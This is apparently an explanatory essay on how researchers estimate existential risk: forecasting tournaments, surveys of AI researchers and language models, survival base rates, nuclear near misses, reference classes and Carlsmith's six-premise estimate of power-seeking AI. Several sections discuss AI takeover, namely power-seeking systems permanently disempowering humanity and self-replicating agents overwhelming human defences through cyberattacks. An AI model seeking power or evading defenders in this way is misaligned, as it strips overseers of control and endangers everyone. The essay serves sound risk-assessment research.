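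The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then refined them in teams, where experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another and wrote up their reasons. FRI gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' answers. The idea is that if everyone works hard to find the truth, the best guess about the others' answers is also the truth.

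FRI counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability for AI, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

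Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proven wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

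Forecasters who did well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately people predict others' forecasts, gave lower estimates. The median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with a community's opinions more than insight into the future.

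### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group's typical member beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which supports pooling, at least for questions of this kind.

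Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. FRI looked at four results, which were AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and its gold-medal standard performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% probability and experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise, as superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than occurred.

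The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the rest. This finding is based on only 38 questions, and the next batch will not resolve until 2030.

The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, but the errors about AI give only limited support to the experts' higher estimates of danger, because most of the disagreement is about what happens once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Among those who replied to a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, while the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster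 who now accepts that AI will arrive early would therefore, by the group's 2022 reasoning, move to about 1% and still be far below the experts. The disagreement shrinks over a longer period, with medians of 3% and 7% by 2200.

### What the totals cover and conceal

A question about extinction "from any cause" covers routes that no participant could describe. Hadshar's tables list separate superforecaster medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war, disease and natural events other than disease. These add up to about 0.47%, less than half the 1% that the same group gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up the way one consistent person's probabilities do, and the disease figures came from a separate survey. The gap is therefore only a rough sign that people were allowing for something else, but a collection of scenarios would not have provided any such sign.

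Asking the same people about several dangers also allows comparisons. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A funder using these forecasts might put nuclear weapons first if the goal were to prevent mass death, but would not if the only concern were extinction.

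But a total doesn't show which route its author has in mind. Of two people who both say 3%, one may fear a virus designed by AI and the other a slow loss of control over the economy, and they would want different precautions. The tournament's participants did use scenarios, but the organisers could learn which ones only because they had also collected written reasons. Sceptics wrote that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task and that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Worried participants replied with possible mechanisms, including bioweapons and attacks on supply chains.

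An aggregate probability also doesn't show why people disagree. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A pooled figure would have matched almost no participant's view. FRI asked the participants to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most. Much of the disagreement came from general views of how the world works, rather than from views specific to AI.

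### Recent surveys and expert panels

The AI Impacts survey remains the main source for what AI researchers in general think, because its organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues. Of the roughly 20,000 people they contacted, 15% replied. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said that the framing of the questions and the organisers' links to funders concerned about AI had biased the results towards alarm.

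AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Its strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI can't account for the result. The whole profession could still be biased, since people who think AI is unimportant seldom become AI researchers. Grace also concedes that the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction alone.

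University College London ran an even larger survey in summer 2024, described in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). It asked over 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. The two surveys measured different things and are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, instead takes the London survey to suggest that researchers are not concerned about existential risk. About 4% of those invited took part in that survey, which makes it the weaker guide to the profession's views.

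Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or copying itself.

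In that study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses on that scale, so the figures are of little use for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe. They also can't be added up, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

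A newer survey asked AI researchers about policy, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026) reported the result in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. It is evidence of concern, but we can't convert it into a probability. A researcher might support a slowdown at a 1% risk of extinction, or because they worry about unemployment.

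FRI's own panel of AI experts combines the two methods by assigning probabilities to short scenarios. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A reader argued that this summary misreported the answers. The exact wording of the question matters, because giving 23% to all these achievements together is a much bolder forecast than giving 23% to a future that is closer to this scenario than to the others.

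### Percentages and odds

A side experiment to the 2022 tournament showed how much wording can affect the answers. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. It then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples of likely and unlikely events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

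One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, and choose a small one to mean "very unlikely". Another is that the examples, many of which were of tiny probabilities, lowered the answers. FRI changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It does show that most of these respondents had no stable figure in mind.

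Critics have asked whether AI researchers' 5% is equally unreliable. AI Impacts answers that a person who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to read as an attempt to express a tiny number. If reflection exposed the mistake, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given much lower answers than the rest, but theirs were similar or slightly higher. These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' median is wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but they don't rule out a tenfold error, which would be enough to erase the gap between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters.

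### Asking language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general version of the AI Impacts question, five times at each available setting. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the human researchers. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% at the bottom of the price range to about 13% at the top.

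Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, which makes their close agreement less impressive. Developers train the models on much the same texts, including reports of the surveys described above, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging

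n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. With no correlation, 241 models are worth 241 opinions. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about ten, and with 0.5 about two. Nobody knows the true correlation, because nobody knows the true risk from which to measure the errors. The narrow spread doesn't help, since models would also agree closely if they had all copied the same mistake.

Kauk suggests a better test: withhold published estimates from a model's training and see whether its answer changes. Until someone does that, the 10% is mainly useful as a record of what chatbots tell people, who may mistake it for a consensus that human experts have never reached. The formula also applies to people, so experts who read the same books and attend the same conferences count as fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

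### Are the numbers fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard all such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster can justify a probability by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each fails for extinction by AI.

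Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree, since even a national election is partly unlike earlier ones. The best reply to them is that a poor reference class justifies a wide range of estimates rather than a low estimate, because a person who calls the risk negligible has no better reference class. Base rates may still help with parts of the question.

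Astronomers can deduce the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can calculate how frequency falls as size increases, and can estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Defenders of existential risk estimates can reply that a model may be useful without such a theory. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, for example, splits an AI catastrophe into steps so that critics can inspect and dispute each one. This is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but the probability of each step is still a judgement.

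Narayanan and Kapoor call such judgements "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that forecasters can't rebut this with their record on other questions, because a record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the second forecaster loses only about a hundredth of a point on each of those events. The average loss is roughly 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points per forecast, and telling that from luck takes around 1 ÷ 0.0001², or a hundred million, forecasts.

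The figure is so large partly because the two people in their example forecast different events, most of which aren't rare. Suppose instead that both forecast the same thousand events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The second forecaster would expect ten to happen, but only about five would. Researchers could usually detect that error, and would learn something about how the forecaster handles ordinary rare events, such as factory explosions. Whether that skill carries over to human extinction is again the reference-class problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds there.

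They add that if policymakers must trust anyone, it should be superforecasters, because this group outperformed specialists in past research. When FRI later checked, the two groups were equally accurate overall and the specialists did better on AI, which weakens this advice.

Grace gives the most direct reply to the whole argument. She accepts that the estimates are rough but says policymakers have no alternative to guessing. A government that leaves AI alone is also betting on a view of the risk, usually an unstated one. She adds that the survey, even without precise estimates, refuted the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

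Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of possible risks and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the danger. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a policy chosen for a wide range of risks should also help if the risk is high. The objection is sound. Their argument is a strong reason not to treat 3% or 5% as a measurement, but it does not justify a government planning as though the figure were close to zero.

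## Base rates, near misses and indicators as proxies

A government that distrusts expert opinion on existential risk can instead have researchers count things such as the years humanity has survived, the crises that almost led to nuclear war, or the inventions that people once feared would end the world. Such a count is a useful proxy only if researchers state how it relates to the probability they want and have a reason to think this relationship holds beyond the cases they have observed.

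Asteroids satisfy both conditions. A century without an impact is weak evidence of safety, but Beard and colleagues note that astronomers can learn more by also counting near misses. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle of that radius has 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. If asteroids cross the circle at random, about one in 3,600 hits the Earth, or slightly more because gravity pulls them in. The same geometry will apply to future asteroids. Proxies for other existential risks are much less closely linked to the catastrophes they stand for.

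### Humanity's survival so far

One way to estimate the natural risk of human extinction is to add up the probabilities of known hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, but this may leave some out. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of humanity instead, since humanity has survived every natural hazard so far, including any that nobody has identified.

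If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second bound falls to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three bounds come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

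The "one in ten" is the chance of surviving this long if the annual risk is 1 in 87,000. The chance that the risk is that high is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible such a risk was before anyone looked at the record.

People can only study a past that they survived. Ćirković and colleagues thought this would bias estimates like these, but Thomas disagreed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that it could, and calculate how large the bias would be.

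They first suppose that the ability to study one's own past arises by chance, with the same probability every year. Even if this ability takes far longer than 200,000 years on average to arise, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, because a high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to appear. For example, if a species typically lasts 1,000 years and takes a million years on average to produce observers, the few species that succeed will mostly do so within the first few thousand years. Their scientists will look back on a short history, so a history of 200,000 years is still evidence against a high extinction rate.

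The bias becomes severe only if observers need a nearly fixed time to appear. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species with scientists would have survived that long, and those scientists could not use their species' survival to estimate the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible. Artwork and advanced tools had appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

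They also check the bounds against evidence that is unlikely to be biased by the existence of human scientists. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The highest estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 per million species each year, well below the first two bounds but slightly above the tightest. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every six million years.

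These bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they don't limit the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. They are still useful for testing some claims about modern risks. Anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to argue that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times, or 870 times under the tightest bound.

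### How a record can improve while the risk grows

The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accidents until July 2000. The survival formula also applies to flights. A fatal crash rate of about 2.3 ÷ n per flight would leave a one-in-ten chance of n flights without a fatal crash, so every safe flight lowered the upper bound on the risk. But the aircraft were aging. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* cites a magazine report that Air France found cracks in the wings of four of its six Concordes the day before the crash. The upper bound kept falling while the risk of the next flight probably grew, because the formula assumes that an old aircraft is as safe as a new one.

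Partial failures gave a better warning. Concorde's tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a tyre burst on runway debris, the pieces ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the fire brought the aircraft down. The fleet had already had repeated tyre bursts and tank punctures. Hellman argues that engineers could have estimated the chances of a fire and a crash following from those on other aircraft, and might well have grounded Concorde as a result.

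### Near misses in nuclear history

Hellman wants analysts to treat nuclear deterrence the same way. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. When he wrote, the coin had landed on tails 66 times in a row, but in some years it teetered on its edge before falling, most obviously during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) may contain the largest collection of such incidents, with 60 entries that include false alarms, crises and the Second World War. The paper also describes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin. Baum and colleagues decline to calculate a probability from the incidents because they would have to judge how close each one came to war, and experts disagree about that.

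That judgement makes an enormous difference. If n independent incidents have probabilities p₁ to pₙ of leading to nuclear war, then

P(at least one war) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With sixty independent incidents, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 6% if each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, 45% if each has a 1% chance, and 95% if each has a 5% chance.

Participants in the Cuban crisis disagreed by more than that. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Some of the facts are also in dispute. In one account, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. In another, Arkhipov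 helped to calm the captain, who never came close to launching it. Hellman suggests a probability of about 25% that the submarine would have used the torpedo if the first account is right. If the second is right, the probability was close to zero.

People can also draw opposite lessons from the same incident. When an officer correctly dismisses a false alarm, historians can disagree over whether it shows a faulty warning system or a sensible officer. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Bruno Tertrais, whom Baum and colleagues cite for the opposing view, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war.

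Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He thinks 10% is too high because the world would then have been very unlikely to get through 66 years without one. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before civilisation faced a significant chance of destruction. At a rate of one Cuban-style crisis every 66 years, there would be 15 in a thousand years, and he expects at least one of them to end in nuclear war.

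This lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If such a crisis has a one in three chance of leading to war, which was Kennedy's lower figure, the chance of getting through 15 of them without war is about 0.2%. With Bundy's one in 100, it is 86%, and such crises would add only about 0.015% a year to the risk. *Less Hollywood More Car Crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, reports that Hellman's 2008 estimate for a crisis of this type was 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He had chosen cautious figures to avoid sounding alarmist, and has since stopped doing so.

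Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considers three routes to nuclear war and estimates an expected probability of above 50% over the previous 66 years, or about 1% a year. Hellman's similar estimate supports this figure only modestly, since both draw on much the same history.

Even a reliable probability of nuclear war would not be an existential risk. Baum divides the calculation in two:

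P(existential catastrophe from an event) = P(event) × P(severe enough, given the event).

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the second factor by supposing that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction. Kennedy's lower figure then gives an extinction risk in 1962 of 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural risk. But 1962 was exceptional. Spread over 66 years, the same risk averages about 1 in 200,000 a year, which is below that bound but above the tightest one. Near misses can't be used to estimate the 0.1%, because it depends on what would happen to the survivors of a war.

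### Reference classes for AI

Humanity has no long record of surviving advanced AI, so some researchers look for older events that resemble its arrival. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected frequencies from several reference classes as starting points to adjust in light of other evidence. The starting points for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives his figures for a fifty-year period.

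| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimates | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species, such as humans | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that once seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
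| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is over 1,200 times the lowest. Each class has arguments for and against it. Many arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general, so they should also apply to what intelligent animals did to other species. But humans drove animals extinct partly by hunting them and clearing their habitats, and an AI might have no similar reason to harm people. Asteroids are among the threats scientists understand best, but asteroids don't plan or respond to human defences.

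The figure for inventions shows how much can depend on the method of counting. No invention has caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption, under which n harmless inventions give the next one a probability of

0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

Seven harmless inventions would give an estimate of about 6%, and 81 would give about 0.6%. An analyst can therefore raise the estimate tenfold by grouping 81 inventions into seven broad categories, without learning anything new about them. Another common assumption is that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. It gives 1 ÷ (n + 2), which roughly doubles both figures.

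Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that favours its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which one a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction can base that estimate on the effect of humans on other animals, but not on asteroids. The collection is useful for this, but averaging the classes is harder to justify because the result depends on weights that Freitas-Groff sets partly by intuition.

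He also estimates how much of humanity's present resources AI might come to control. His averages are about 16–26%, compared with 0.03–4% for extinction. He argues that existential risk should be higher than the extinction estimate, because it also includes permanent disempowerment, but lower than the resource estimate, because an AI that controlled many resources might use them to people's benefit.

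### Questions with early answers

Another approach is to look for near-term events that would change people's estimates. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about human extinction by 2100, but nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Beard and colleagues suggest prediction markets on related events instead, such as whether a terrorist group will detonate a nuclear weapon.

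The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, developed a method for finding such questions about AI. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters. They asked each to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and to name plausible earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or didn't happen.

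Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%. She gives a certain warning sign a 5% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 10% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't appear, x, has to satisfy

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × x = 1%,

so x is about 0.53%. She has committed herself to becoming less worried if 2030 passes without the warning sign. A question is informative if she expects the answer to change her estimate a lot, taking into account how likely each answer is. A dramatic but nearly impossible event scores low.

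McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 scored as more informative than all ten. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. One of the best asked whether AI systems would take away people's rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing mass deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, scored only 6.34% of the maximum possible, so even knowing its answer would leave most of the uncertainty.

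Forecasters using this method state the link between an indicator and the risk in advance, whereas with most other proxies people interpret it afterwards, but the link is still an opinion. The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most useful, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had managed to align AI, so the same news could change the two groups' estimates differently. The ninefold difference is also uncertain because only eight people rated most questions. In 2030 researchers can check whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would, but they can't check whether those changes are correct.

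### Indicators from ecology

In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use ecological models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of AI risk. The models link indicators to dangers mathematically, provided that AI systems behave enough like the populations in the models.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models AI agents that can set up further agents as a population. Successful cyberattacks add members, and human defences remove them. If the agents work alone, the population grows only if each one is capable enough. If they collaborate, larger groups are more likely to succeed, so the population grows rapidly once it passes a critical size.

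For example, suppose defenders remove 5% of the agents each day, while each agent creates new ones at a daily rate of 0.1% multiplied by the size of the population. The critical size is then 50, so a group of 40 shrinks and a group of 60 grows, although the individual agents are equally capable. An observer who saw the group of 40 shrinking might conclude that the defences worked, even though 20 more agents would overwhelm them.

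These numbers are invented, and the paper's model is a "toy theory" not intended for precise predictions. The model gives a reason to monitor the number of agents as well as their individual abilities. To use that number as a proxy for existential risk, researchers would also have to estimate the critical size for real systems and the chance that a growing population would cause a catastrophe.

### How well researchers use these methods

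Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria: how well they use the available evidence (rigour), how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group can use them (accessibility), and how much their results help people who set policy (utility). The table shows six of the ten.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
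| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi studies | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

No method did well on everything. About 45% of the sources reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data or a model.

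Their more serious criticism is that researchers keep citing poor applications of these methods when better estimates exist. Many cite one estimate of the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions that volcanologists often consider too pessimistic. Several cite a 2006 working paper for a figure on human extinction, although its author never published it and no version is available online. A simple model can also give a false impression of objectivity. Two groups of researchers used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

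Baum pointed out that methods rated as easier to use also tend to be rated as giving worse results. He concluded that there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis. The ratings are informal judgements, however, and the pattern has exceptions. For example, Beard and colleagues rated a survey that gives more weight to better forecasters as harder to use than an ordinary survey, but no better on any other criterion.

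In their response, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but say that the field could easily improve both ease and quality. As they noted in their original review, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and publishing a range and the reasoning behind it takes little effort. Beard and colleagues suspect that researchers often avoid doing so to protect their reputations, because a range makes them look less authoritative and stated reasons give critics something to attack.

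Baum also questions whether a probability is always necessary. If a precaution reduces a danger and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking regardless of the size of the risk. Hellman similarly argues that Concorde's tyre failures deserved more attention, with or without an estimate of the chance of a crash.

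## Estimating a catastrophe step by step

Hellman proposed estimating the chance of a Concorde crash from tyre failures and what might follow them. This method, called decomposition, can also be used to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe scenario. The analyst reduces the scenario to a few general steps, judges how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. Airlines had records of burst tyres, but the probability of nearly every step in an AI catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

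### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It considers what he calls APS systems. These would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy, and would make and carry out plans using a realistic picture of what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

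| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
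| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected that building a useful system that would never seek power in any circumstances would be very difficult. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet, and they can test it, train it against seeking power and limit what it can do. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and damage on that scale is far less severe than humans losing control. A disaster of that size might also provoke bans or stricter rules.

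He asked readers to put very little weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall probability to more than 10% without changing the six published probabilities.

Readers can also revise the estimate themselves. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain can divide 5.1% by 52%, the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for them, and get about 9.9%. The estimate nearly doubles even if the reader is no more pessimistic than Carlsmith was about whether AI will seek power or whether people could stop it.

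### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities and published them with *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive computer model, gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%.

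Thorstad's figure is tiny mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, which multiply to one in 200,000. He was more confident than Carlsmith about AI progress, giving the first premise 75%.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. Their median answers were 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three, all higher than Carlsmith's, and 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three, all much lower. The first three multiply to 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, and the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The superforecasters put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%. Multiplying their medians gives a lower figure, 0.2%, but the medians need not be consistent with one another.

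A direct forecast would have shown only that the superforecasters put the risk at 1% and Carlsmith put it at 5%. The steps show that they were more pessimistic than he was about building AI that doesn't seek power, but far more confident that people would contain power-seeking AI. They also doubted that losing power to AI would necessarily ruin humanity's future.

A survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Bates, found a similar division among 42 people interested in AI risk. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave an average probability of 76% that an AI able to cause a lot of damage would disempower humanity. The others gave it roughly even odds. The two groups differed little on the other steps, so evidence about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI would do more to settle their disagreement than evidence about when AI will arrive.

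### Four ways to survive

People often dismiss stories of AI catastrophe as speculative. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reply that anyone who expects humanity to survive also relies on a story about the future, usually an unstated one. They describe four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
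- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Some AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If F₁ to F₄ are the failures, then

P(catastrophe) = P(F₁) × P(F₂, given F₁) × P(F₃, given F₁ and F₂) × P(F₄, given F₁, F₂ and F₃).

If a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is about 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is only 0.01%. Moderate differences in the estimate for each safeguard therefore produce an enormous difference in the total risk.

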